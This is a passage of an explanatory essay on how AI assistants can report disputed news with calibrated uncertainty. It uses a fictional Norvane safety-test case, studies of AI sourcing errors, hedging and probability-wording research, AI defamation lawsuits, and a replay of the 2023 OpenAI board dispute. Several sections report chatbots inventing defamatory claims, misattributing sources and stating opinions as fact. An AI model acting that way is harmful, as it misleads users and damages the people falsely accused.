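|---|---|---|---|
| A. The chief scientist did not leave by choice | 63% | The newsletter's two unnamed people | Her own account |
| B. Norvane skipped the test | 62% | The former engineer, plus the newsletter's two people, who may have heard it from her | The test log |
| C. The chief executive knew | 31% | The newsletter's two people | A message or minutes |
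| D. The test was the reason she left | 19% | A hint in the newsletter | Messages between board members |
| E. The chief executive is reckless | None | The user's opinion | Agreement on what counts as reckless |

Claim A started at 67% and falls by the same ratio as B. The figures for C and D assume that if Norvane skipped the test, there is a 50% chance that the chief executive knew and a 30% chance that the board acted because of the skipped test.

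The newsletter is right only if A, B and C are all true, and that can't be more likely than C alone, at 31%. "The story is probably true" would therefore be a bad summary of this table, even though A and B are each more likely true than false.

The assistant should start with the claim that matters most to the user's decision, and say how likely it is, whose account it depends on, how that person would know, and what evidence is missing. It shouldn't recite the whole table, and it can leave out claims that the user didn't ask about and doesn't need.

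### Reporting an allegation and asserting it

An assistant that writes "Norvane skipped the test" vouches for the claim. If it writes "A newsletter, citing two unnamed people, reports that Norvane skipped the test", it vouches only for what the newsletter published, and the sentence stays true even if the log later shows that the test took place. Attribution is therefore necessary, but it doesn't tell a user whether the story is true, so the assistant also has to give its own estimate and label it as an estimate.

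Small changes of wording can affect how reliable a claim seems. "Revealed", "admitted" and "confirmed" imply that what follows is true, "claimed" hints that it isn't, and "said" implies neither. "Allegedly" leaves out who made the allegation, and "reports say" makes one newsletter sound like several sources.

AI assistants often get attribution wrong. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. The most common was sourcing, which was a significant problem in 31% of answers. Some cited pages that didn't support the claim, and others cited nothing. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with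 no more than 24% for any other assistant.

In 6% of answers, the journalists found a significant failure to separate opinion from fact. Copilot took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated it as fact. It did the same with the White House's explanation of how it had calculated tariffs, which several economists had disputed. Gemini made the opposite kind of mistake when it listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán. SVT had reported the criticism, not made it. In the Norvane case, the equivalent mistake would be to write "the newsletter accuses the chief executive" when the newsletter was passing on what two people had told it.

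An attribution can also fail to identify who made a claim. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited one claim to a Wikipedia page. That page credited "some media outlets" and linked to a paywalled newspaper article, so a reader couldn't find out whose view it was. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but don't support it.

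The broadcasters had a stake in the results, because they were judging how other companies' products used their own journalism. They also asked the assistants to use their material where possible, which may have led to some of the false attributions to them. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% to 67%, depending on which broadcaster did the rating. The BBC's own figures suggest some progress. Between December 2024 and mid-2025, the share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share that confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%.

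All of these products have changed since. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still gave the 2025 figures in July.

### Hedges that don't inform

Adding "maybe" doesn't make an answer properly uncertain. In *What Did They Mean?* (April 2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues examined how models interpret ambiguous social situations. They wrote 24 prompts about dates, teachers, supervisors and friends, such as one from an employee whose supervisor had been cold in two meetings although "nothing explicit happened". GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash each answered all 24.

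In 63 of the 72 responses, the model used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but built the answer around one favored reading. Claude did so in 22 of its 24 responses. Nine responses left the question open. Sixty-three responses also gave advice that made sense only if a particular reading was correct. For example, Gemini wrote that it would "lean more toward" one explanation of a friend's unpaid debt, then recommended a gentle conversation that suited that explanation.

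The study is small, and the models date from March 2025. One researcher did the coding, and nobody checked whether a second person would agree. The system prompt also told the models that they were helping someone interpret the situation, which invites an interpretation. Favoring one reading isn't always a mistake, because one explanation can be more likely than the others. For example, friends who forget a debt may be more common than friends who dodge one.

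Yuan and colleagues suggest separating what the user observed from what the model infers, which suits a dispute well. They also suggest presenting several interpretations without ranking them too early, but in a dispute this could easily hide what the assistant has learned. If the assistant thinks D has a 19% chance of being true, it should say that other reasons for the departure are more likely.

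A hedge informs the reader only if the assistant words more certain and less certain claims differently. Suppose a calibrated assistant gives five claims a credence of 20% and another five 80%. If it writes "may have" for all ten, the reader can do no better than treat each as 50% likely, for a Brier score of 0.25. If the wording lets the reader tell the two groups apart, the expected score improves to 0.16. Reporters' hedges were informative in Ahern and Sosyura's merger study, where rumors reported with more weak words came true less often.

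"May have" also fails to explain the doubt. If the assistant writes "Nobody has published the log", the user knows what is missing and where to look.

### Words and numbers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office responsible, later recalled that he had meant about a 65 percent chance. When he asked his colleagues, who had all agreed to the wording, what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

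American intelligence agencies now have a common scale. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2015, assigns a range to each term:

| Term | Range | Norvane claim |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | D |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | C |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | A, B |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | |
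| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | |

A scale helps only readers who know it. Wintle and colleagues tested this scale on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (2019). Without a guide to the terms, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. Putting the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", raised this to 66%. A link to the full table or a pop-up note didn't help much, presumably because few people opened them. Budescu and colleagues found a similar result across 24 countries in 2014, using sentences from United Nations climate reports. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and adding numbers reduced the gap.

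Phrases that express similar probabilities can also lead readers to different decisions. In experiments by the Norwegian psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, people were much more willing to recommend a treatment when there was "some possibility" that it would help than when it was "quite uncertain" that it would, although they took both phrases to mean similar probabilities. This matters for claims in the middle of the scale. Before the engineer spoke, the credence in claim B was 36%, which ICD 203 would call "unlikely". Many users would read that as a dismissal, although a better than one-in-three chance that a product is untested is a good reason for a customer to wait. They would be less likely to misread "about one chance in three".

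An exact figure such as "62%" looks like a measurement, although it rests on assumed probabilities. An assistant should therefore round it ("about 60%") or give a range, and add a plain phrase such as "more likely than not".

### Probability and quality of evidence

A user can't tell from a probability how much evidence is behind it. Suppose the assistant's credence in claim B is 62% on the first evening and still 62% a year later, after an inquiry has questioned everyone involved and found that someone destroyed the log. The first evening's figure could change overnight, so waiting to decide may be worthwhile. A year later, the figure probably won't change, so a customer who is still waiting should decide.

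ICD 203 uses the terms in the table for how likely something is, and "confidence" for how good the basis for that judgment is. It tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misunderstand. An assistant can follow this rule without the jargon: "It's more likely than not that Norvane skipped the test. That estimate rests on very few people's accounts, and one document could overturn it."

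### The case against heavy hedging

Hedging has some benefits. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers contained phrases like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right.

Vague doubt seems to reduce trust more than precise doubt. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Giving a range around a figure, such as an unemployment total, reduced trust in it only slightly. Saying only in words that the figure might be higher or lower reduced trust more. An assistant can therefore be exact about its uncertainty with little loss of trust.

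Too many qualifications can also hide the answer. A user who has to read six of them before learning that Norvane probably skipped the test may stop reading before they reach it. If the assistant hedges established facts as heavily as rumors, the user can't tell which is which. Once someone has authenticated a log showing that the test never took place, "some allege that Norvane skipped the test" misleads the user, like false balance. Heavy hedging protects the assistant, because nobody can show that "it may be true" was wrong, but the user still has to decide whether to install the product.

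### When the answer could be libel

Attributing a claim to its source doesn't fully protect an assistant's developer from legal liability. In the United States and many other countries, someone who repeats a defamatory statement can be as liable as the person who first made it, even if they name the source. "A newsletter reports that the chief executive knew" could therefore be libel if he didn't know. Leaving out his name makes little difference, because Norvane has only one chief executive.

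There are exceptions, such as fair reports of court proceedings. American plaintiffs also usually have to prove that the statement was false and that the publisher was at fault. Private individuals generally have to show at least negligence, while public figures have to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. In *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court gave a story based wholly on "an unverified anonymous telephone call" as an example of likely recklessness. In England, the publisher generally has to prove that the statement was true.

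Courts are still working out how these rules apply to AI. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to techyes' *Anti diversity activist robby starbuck is suing google now*, the court found that Walters hadn't shown actual malice. The journalist hadn't believed the claim, and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

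The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over its chatbot's false statement that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol, then dropped the case after a settlement on undisclosed terms. He is also suing Google over alleged false statements that he had committed sexual assault. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss that case in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026). Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes her as calling the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law", though she decided the motion on ordinary precedents. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't establish that Google defamed him.

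In a third case, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), the author James Keene is suing Google over an AI-generated statement that, "according to Wikipedia", he was serving a life sentence. Keene alleges that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If he is right, the attribution made the falsehood more believable. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that a German court has held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews and that Google is challenging the ruling.

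The American cases all concern statements that the plaintiffs say an AI system made up, so they don't settle whether an assistant is liable for accurately repeating a newsletter's accusation. Section 230, an American law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the legal scholars Volokh and Bambauer discuss why the law doesn't cover text that an AI generates. It is less clear whether the law covers a word-for-word quotation in an AI's answer.

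To limit both legal risk and harm to the person accused, the assistant should include the denial, keep the source's uncertainty, and avoid volunteering accusations against individuals that the user doesn't need. It should also give the facts behind its conclusions, since American courts give more protection to an opinion when the speaker accurately states the facts it is based on. But an assistant that refused to discuss any accusation until a court had ruled, just to avoid lawsuits, would be useless to Norvane's customers.

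### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for more than caution in their published guidelines for model behavior. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranks possible responses from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Its rule of thumb is that the model should express uncertainty when this "would (or should) influence the user's behavior".

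The rule of thumb works well for disputes, but the ranking is harder to apply. An estimate of "about 60%" can't be judged right or wrong on the day it is given, and it may be months before anyone finds out whether Norvane ran the test. A model that took the ranking literally might also say nothing whenever it thought a claim was more likely false than true, even though a 36% chance would be important to a customer.

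Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, asks Claude to be calibrated and to convey no more or less confidence than it has. It says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". On contested political and moral questions, it asks Claude to give balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions, but adds that "none of this licenses false balance". This reticence applies mainly where people disagree about values or the evidence is genuinely ambiguous, so it would fit claim E, that the chief executive is reckless, much better than claim B, which is about whether something happened.

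### Three answers about Norvane

A customer who plans to install Norvane's product on Monday asks whether the company really skipped its safety test and got rid of its chief scientist to cover it up. Here is an overconfident answer:

> Yes, Norvane skipped a required safety test, and its chief executive knew. When the chief scientist objected, the company forced her out. Several outlets have confirmed the story, and Norvane has refused to release the test log. I recommend against installing the product.

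The advice is reasonable, because this customer should postpone at any credence above 10%. But nearly everything the answer says before the advice goes beyond the evidence. Nobody has reported that the test was required, that the chief scientist objected, or that anyone asked Norvane for the log. The "several outlets" are mostly copies of one newsletter. The answer also states claims C and D as facts, although their credences are only 31% and 19%, and C accuses an identifiable man.

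An empty answer avoids all of these mistakes:

> Some sources allege that Norvane may have skipped a safety test, which the company disputes, and the situation is still developing. The chief scientist's departure could be related, or it may have another explanation. It's best to wait for official information and consult multiple sources.

The assistant could have written this whether it thought the story was 5% or 95% likely to be true, so the customer learns almost nothing about how likely it is. "Official information" would come from Norvane, which is a party to the dispute, and "multiple sources" would lead the customer to the copies. The assistant also recommends waiting without saying what to wait for.

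A good answer is longer, because it gives its reasons:

> Nobody has proved that Norvane skipped the test, but I'd put the chance at about 60%. A former engineer told a newspaper that the test never took place. A newsletter reports the same from two unnamed people, who may have heard it from her. Norvane calls the reports "inaccurate and misleading" but hasn't said that it ran the test. The newsletter also reports that the chief scientist was forced out. That's plausible, but I found no other source for it, and no solid evidence that the test was the reason. The test log would settle whether the test took place, so I'd ask Norvane for it and hold off installing until you've seen it, if a delay wouldn't cause you much trouble.

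The first sentence gives a fair picture even if the customer forwards only that. The customer had assumed a cover-up, and the answer corrects this without lecturing. It treats the engineer and the newsletter's sources as possibly one source, and separates what Norvane denied from what it didn't address. It leaves out the chief executive because the customer didn't ask about him and whether he knew makes no difference to Monday's decision. If the customer does ask, the assistant can say that only the newsletter reports that he knew, and that this is less likely than not.

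## The procedure applied to the 2023 OpenAI board dispute

Norvane is fictional, so its case can't show whether the procedure works on real disputes. OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive, Sam Altman, is a better test. That dispute also began with a vague announcement and a few unnamed sources, but several of the people involved have since testified under oath.

The nonprofit board that governed OpenAI dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had done so because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The remaining directors were Ilya Sutskever, who was also the chief scientist, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and replaced her within days with an outsider, Emmett Shear. More than 700 employees threatened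 to quit, and Altman returned late on Tuesday.

Three claims circulated that week:

- Altman had misled directors about something important, by what he said or what he left out (the candor claim).
- Worry about AI safety was the board's main reason for dismissing him (the safety claim).
- A staff letter about a research breakthrough helped prompt the dismissal (the letter claim).

Suppose a user had asked an assistant about them on the evening of Saturday 18 November, and again on Friday 24 November. The assistant could have used only what was public at the time. As with Norvane, the probabilities are assumptions.

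### Had Altman misled the directors?

On the first evening, the candor claim had the best support of the three. It came from the people Altman had supposedly misled, in an official statement that he could challenge in court. But the directors also needed to justify a dismissal that had shocked the company. Suppose the assistant initially gave the claim a 30% chance of being true, and thought the board had a 50% chance of announcing this reason if it was true and a 10% chance if it wasn't. Its credence would rise to 68%, or a range of about 55–80%.

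The board didn't specify in its announcement who had observed what. Each director might have caught Altman saying something untrue, or all four might have relied on one person's account. The board also said it had followed "a deliberative review process", which outsiders couldn't check.

By 24 November the directors had repeated the accusation without adding an example. Field's *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* quotes their Sunday statement that Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined their supervision of the company. *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI was precipitated by letter*, an online discussion from the time, quotes a news report that Shear couldn't get the board's detailed reasoning in writing. One participant pointed out that the board might still have given him some reason.

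With hundreds of employees threatening to leave, the directors had a strong incentive to produce an example if they had one. Suppose there was a 60% chance of hearing no example all week if the accusation was true, perhaps because the directors were following legal advice or protecting informants, and a 90% chance if it was false. The credence in the accusation would then drop from 68% to 59%, with a range of about 45–75%. Sutskever had also signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return, but this was weak evidence against the accusation, because he might have changed his mind about the consequences of the dismissal but not about the facts.

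### Was safety the main reason?

On Saturday morning, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff in a memo that the dismissal followed a "breakdown in communications" and was not a response to "malfeasance" or to anything related to the company's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices". Safety concerns had been an obvious possible explanation, because OpenAI's stated mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity.

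Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) and Reuters' *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"* (2023) both relied on this memo, and Fortune (2023) included it in a summary of the day's news, so all three outlets were reporting the same document. Lightcap wasn't a director, so he could know the board's motive only from someone who was. He also had customers and investors to reassure. His wording didn't rule out a concern about the pace of AI development, since a board could have that concern without finding fault with any safety "practice".

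Safety was only one of the reported motives. An unnamed person told BNN Bloomberg (2023) that Sutskever and his allies disliked that Altman was using OpenAI's name to try to raise money for new businesses, and worried about how those businesses would be governed.

The assistant might have started with 30% credence that safety was the main reason. It might also have thought such a memo had a 40% chance of appearing if that was true and a 70% chance if it wasn't. Its credence would then fall to 20%, with a fair range of 10–35%. The estimate would have been much the same on 24 November, because the week's main new report listed a safety concern as only one of several grievances.

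### The letter nobody had seen

On 18 November nobody had publicly reported a letter, so even a 2% credence that one existed would have been too high. On the night of 22 November, Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Tong, Dastin and Hu, 2023), which cited "two people familiar with the matter". They said that before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery reportedly involved a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-Star"), which could solve grade-school mathematics problems. The reporters hadn't seen the letter, and its supposed authors didn't respond to them.

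The same night, The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023) cited a person familiar with the matter who said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no role. The blog post *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* pointed out that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. That count doesn't settle much, because a director would know whether the letter arrived, while an employee might know only that colleagues had written one. Neither outlet made clear which kind of source it had.

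Murati's apparent confirmation of the Reuters story may have been circular. One of Reuters' two sources said she had told employees about Q* and a letter to the board. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that she had only told them what the media were about to report, without commenting on its accuracy. If so, she was not an independent third source, because Reuters had asked OpenAI about the letter, she had told staff about the story, and a source had told Reuters what she said. Still, the spokesperson didn't deny that a letter existed.

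The day before the board dismissed him, Altman said publicly that OpenAI had recently pushed "the frontier of discovery forward". His remark was evidence of a research advance, but not of a letter or of any effect on the board.

The assistant should have estimated separately whether the board received a letter and whether that letter helped prompt the dismissal. For the first, it could start at 50%, the middle of the range suggested earlier for published accusations. If The Verge had a 50% chance of finding someone to deny that the board received a letter when none had arrived, and a 15–30% chance when one had, the denial would lower the probability to between 23% and 38%. Even Reuters' sources called the letter "one factor among a longer list of grievances", so the chance that it helped prompt the dismissal, if it arrived, was perhaps 50%. The probability that both parts of the claim are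 true is then roughly 10–20%.

A user who asked on 24 November whether OpenAI had fired Altman over a dangerous discovery could have received this answer:

> The board probably didn't fire Altman because of the reported discovery. Two unnamed people told Reuters that researchers had warned the board about it in a letter before the firing, but Reuters hasn't seen the letter, and someone else told The Verge that the board never got one. Even Reuters' sources call the letter one grievance among several. The board says Altman wasn't consistently candid, but it hasn't given an example. The letter, or a director speaking on the record, would do most to settle this.

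ChatGPT should also have mentioned that the question concerned its own maker.

### How the claims have fared

| Claim | 18 November | 24 November | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman had misled directors | 55–80% | 45–75% | Probably true as worded, but Altman disputes it and his intent is unclear |
| Safety was the main reason | 10–35% | 10–35% | Probably false as worded |
| A letter helped prompt the dismissal | Under 2% | 10–20% | Probably false |

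The claim about the letter weakened within days. The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who denied that the board had received a letter and doubted that anyone had written one. One of them may have been The Verge's source, so the two reports may have only two sources between them, not three.

In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. The firm found that the board's decision to remove Altman didn't arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This counts against both the safety claim and the letter claim. But OpenAI published only the summary, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes, and OpenAI expressed full confidence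 in Altman in the same announcement.

The finding on safety is more convincing because some of Altman's critics later gave similar reasons. Helen Toner and Mira Murati testified in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder, that accused OpenAI and Altman of abandoning the company's charitable mission and went to trial in 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Murati called her own criticism of Altman "completely management related". Neither had an obvious reason to protect OpenAI's reputation for safety.

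Safety was still relevant. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Directors may have cared so much about honesty because they thought the technology was dangerous. Anyone who counts that as a safety motive will think the safety claim was partly right.

On candor, WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This confirms what the directors believed but doesn't show that they were right. The firm also found that they acted without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". An assistant would therefore have been wrong to give much weight to the announcement's phrase "deliberative review process".

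In May 2024 Toner said on a podcast that executives had given the board evidence of Altman "lying and being manipulative in different situations". This began to identify who had observed his conduct, and it showed that at least some of the directors' evidence was secondhand.

### What Sutskever knew secondhand

Sutskever gave a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) in Musk's case on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he describes a 52-page memo that he wrote for the three other directors, at their request, before the dismissal. The memo accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati.

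| Accusation in the memo | Where it came from | What Sutskever checked |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misrepresented the opinion of OpenAI's lawyer, Jason Kwon, on a safety review | Murati | He didn't ask Kwon |
| Altman's previous employer, Y Combinator, had pushed him out for similar behavior | Lightcap told Murati, who told Sutskever | He didn't ask Lightcap |
| Altman set Murati and another executive against each other | Murati | He named no other source |
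| Altman told Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Sutskever heard at least his own half | He was a firsthand witness to that half |

The Y Combinator accusation passed through at least two relays before it reached the other directors. With the relay probabilities assumed for Norvane, a chain that long would have raised a credence only from 20% to 29%. The day after the dismissal, Lightcap, the supposed origin of the accusation, wrote the memo denying malfeasance.

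Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people the memo named, Sutskever answered, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had "fully believed" Murati. He had thought he knew "through secondhand knowledge" whether Altman had supported or opposed the safety review, but said, "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it."

He didn't withdraw the accusation. When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He said he had learned how important firsthand knowledge is "for matters like this", and he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation".

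Sutskever was much better placed to investigate than a newspaper reader. He worked with the people in the memo and, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), spent about a year collecting evidence. But he kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would make the board's discussions "disappear". Asking Kwon or Lightcap could have alerted Altman, so the need for secrecy might have discouraged Sutskever from checking with them even if he had thought of it.

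According to Field, Toner testified that Murati's conversations with the other directors were a significant factor in their decision. They had therefore heard from Murati directly and again through the memo. If they treated these as two sources, they counted some of her evidence twice. Readers could have made a bigger error of the same kind by treating the four directors' agreement as four independent sources.

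The deposition has its own slant. OpenAI's lawyer, who had a strong incentive to expose the memo's weaknesses, asked the questions about secondhand evidence. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. But he had already been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he may have been too ready to believe Murati.

Part of the memo now has firsthand support. Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department thought a new model didn't need a safety board's review. She then asked Jason Kwon, and "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing." Sutskever seems to have passed on her account accurately, but her testimony doesn't independently confirm his memo, because she was his source.

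The accusation also grew stronger in court. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice. Murati testified that she made sure the model she was asked about went through the review. If both meant the same model, the lawyer's claim went beyond her testimony.

### Where public behavior misled

The procedure would have helped most with the letter. An assistant following it would have kept its credence in a dramatic story at 10–20%, recognized the circular confirmation, and counted Lightcap's memo only once. The procedure would have worked less well for the candor claim, because it would have lowered the assistant's credence in that claim during the week.

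An assistant should have read the signatures on the employees' letter backing Altman as evidence about what employees wanted, and hardly at all as evidence about whether he had been honest. Murati was the first to sign, although she had supplied much of the evidence behind the board's complaints. A sensible assistant would probably have assumed from her signature that someone so senior didn't share those complaints. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman was at times deceptive, but that she wanted him to stay because she feared the company would collapse. Sutskever gave a similar reason for supporting his return.

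The board's silence was also misleading, because the board's best examples would probably have exposed Murati as a source. Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team about her role. The assumed 60% chance that the board would withhold real examples was therefore probably too low. At 85%, a week without examples would have left the credence at 67%, almost where it started.

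### What remains disputed

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Altman's opponents confronted him at trial with a list of four witnesses who had testified that he lied to, misled or deceived them: Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley. Altman disagreed and insisted that his dismissal came from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. These witnesses are more accountable than unnamed sources, because lying under oath is a crime. But they aren't four independent observers of the same acts, and Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the dispute.

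The best separate evidence concerns the failure to tell the board about ChatGPT's release in advance. Robertson, Lopatto and Field, in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, report that Toner testified she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the whole board had been very concerned about not hearing beforehand. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has children with him, so she isn't neutral, but her account matches Toner's on a point both would have known firsthand.

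As worded, the candor claim includes omissions, and a credence of around 85% now seems fair. Whether Altman meant to deceive anyone is less certain. Murati heard two incompatible statements, but she would have heard them whether Altman had lied or had misunderstood Kwon. The trial was about OpenAI's charitable mission, so a verdict for either side wouldn't settle whether he meant to deceive.

The full WilmerHale report might help. Zilis complained that the firm hadn't shared what really happened with the public, while Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors who oversaw the review.

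### Hindsight in a replayed case

Using only sources from the time doesn't fully remove hindsight. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it ended. Those who were told rated that ending as more predictable than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

Anyone who assigns probabilities to The Verge's denial today knows that the letter story weakened, and this hindsight may lead them to give the denial too much weight. One way to check is to use the inputs most favorable to the letter claim. If the assistant had started at 65% and ignored The Verge, the claim would still have ended at only about 33%. The answer "probably not" therefore doesn't depend on trusting The Verge's source. The candor estimate is more fragile, because changing one assumption about silence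 removed nearly all of its decline over the week.

Choosing which claims to test can also introduce hindsight. By Saturday evening, Fortune's summary included reports from unnamed sources that Altman was pitching a new company and that investors planned to pressure the board. Replaying the procedure only on claims people still remember leaves it untested on the many forgotten ones.

An article can contain information added after its date, so a replay set on Wednesday night needs the text as it stood that night. Reuters revised the Q* story after publication. According to The Verge, in an early version Murati told staff that the letter "precipitated the board's actions". In Tong and colleagues' version, which included the spokesperson's reply, she said only that someone had sent a letter before the weekend. A later version, which Reuters (2023) dated 24 November, placed the supposed acknowledgment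 in an internal message instead and added concerns about commercializing advances too early.

Another problem is that current language models have probably read about the outcome in training. Telling a model to forget it may not work, since GPT-4.1 did badly when Christian and Mazor asked it to ignore a person's race and gender. A model whose training ended before 17 November 2023 wouldn't know the outcome, but it would also be much weaker than today's assistants. Developers who want to train assistants on replayed disputes therefore need disputes that ended after the model's training cutoff.

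## Testing and training assistants for calibrated judgment

The letter claim got a credence of 10–20% in the OpenAI replay and was probably false, but one claim can't show whether an assistant's percentages are right. To check them, developers need the assistant's answers on hundreds of claims that later evidence has settled.

### Measuring calibration on current events

Evaluators first have to turn each claim into a question with a rule for settling it. The true answer to "Did Norvane skip the safety test?" may never become public. Anyone can settle "By 30 June, will a court, a regulator or Norvane publish a record showing that the test didn't take place?" on 1 July, but this question is narrower, and its answer is no if Norvane skipped the test and hid this well. Forecasting benchmarks use questions like the second one, so they measure how well a system predicts what will become public.

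In a live test, the system answers before anyone knows the outcome. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes live tests on two benchmarks. FutureX posts new questions every week and releases scores about two weeks after developers submit their predictions. The researchers entered two models on ForecastBench on 31 August, and 229 questions had resolved by 16 September.

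A backtest is faster because the system answers questions that have already resolved, using only sources from before a chosen date. But the outcome can leak in through search results or the model's training. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, describes how a model can receive articles written after the event because search results are wrongly dated. The developers of one system, AIA Forecaster, acknowledged leaks in 1.65% of its search results. The model may also remember the outcome from training. The synthesis cites a paper reporting a 52% gap in Brier scores between models pretending not to know an outcome and models that really didn't know it.

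Once the outcomes are in, a reliability curve shows where a system is miscalibrated. The tester sorts the answers by stated probability and checks how many in each group came true. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market where people bet on events. Every question resolved after the models' training had ended. Grouped into five bands, the results for Claude Opus 4.5 were:

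| Stated chance of "yes" | Questions | Average stated chance | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

For a perfectly calibrated model, the last two columns would match, apart from chance. Claude Opus 4.5 was overconfident at both ends of the probability scale. Events it rated very likely happened 69% of the time, and events it rated very unlikely happened about twice as often as it predicted.

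A test with 20 claims rated 90% likely can't reliably distinguish an assistant whose "90%" claims turn out true 90% of the time from one whose "90%" claims turn out true 80% of the time. Even if each claim does have a 90% chance of being true, 16 or fewer of the 20 will turn out true about 13% of the time.

A misunderstood question can also distort the calibration curve. Nel asked for the probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 gave a figure below 50% only once in 300 questions. Since it answered 65% of the questions correctly and only 40% resolved "yes", it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no". Nel's curve counts those figures as failed predictions of "yes", which makes GPT-5.2 look much more overconfident than it probably was. The error rate among answers with a figure above 90% is less affected by this problem. It ranged from 15% to 32% across the five models,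 but would have been below 10% for a calibrated model.

### How well current systems forecast

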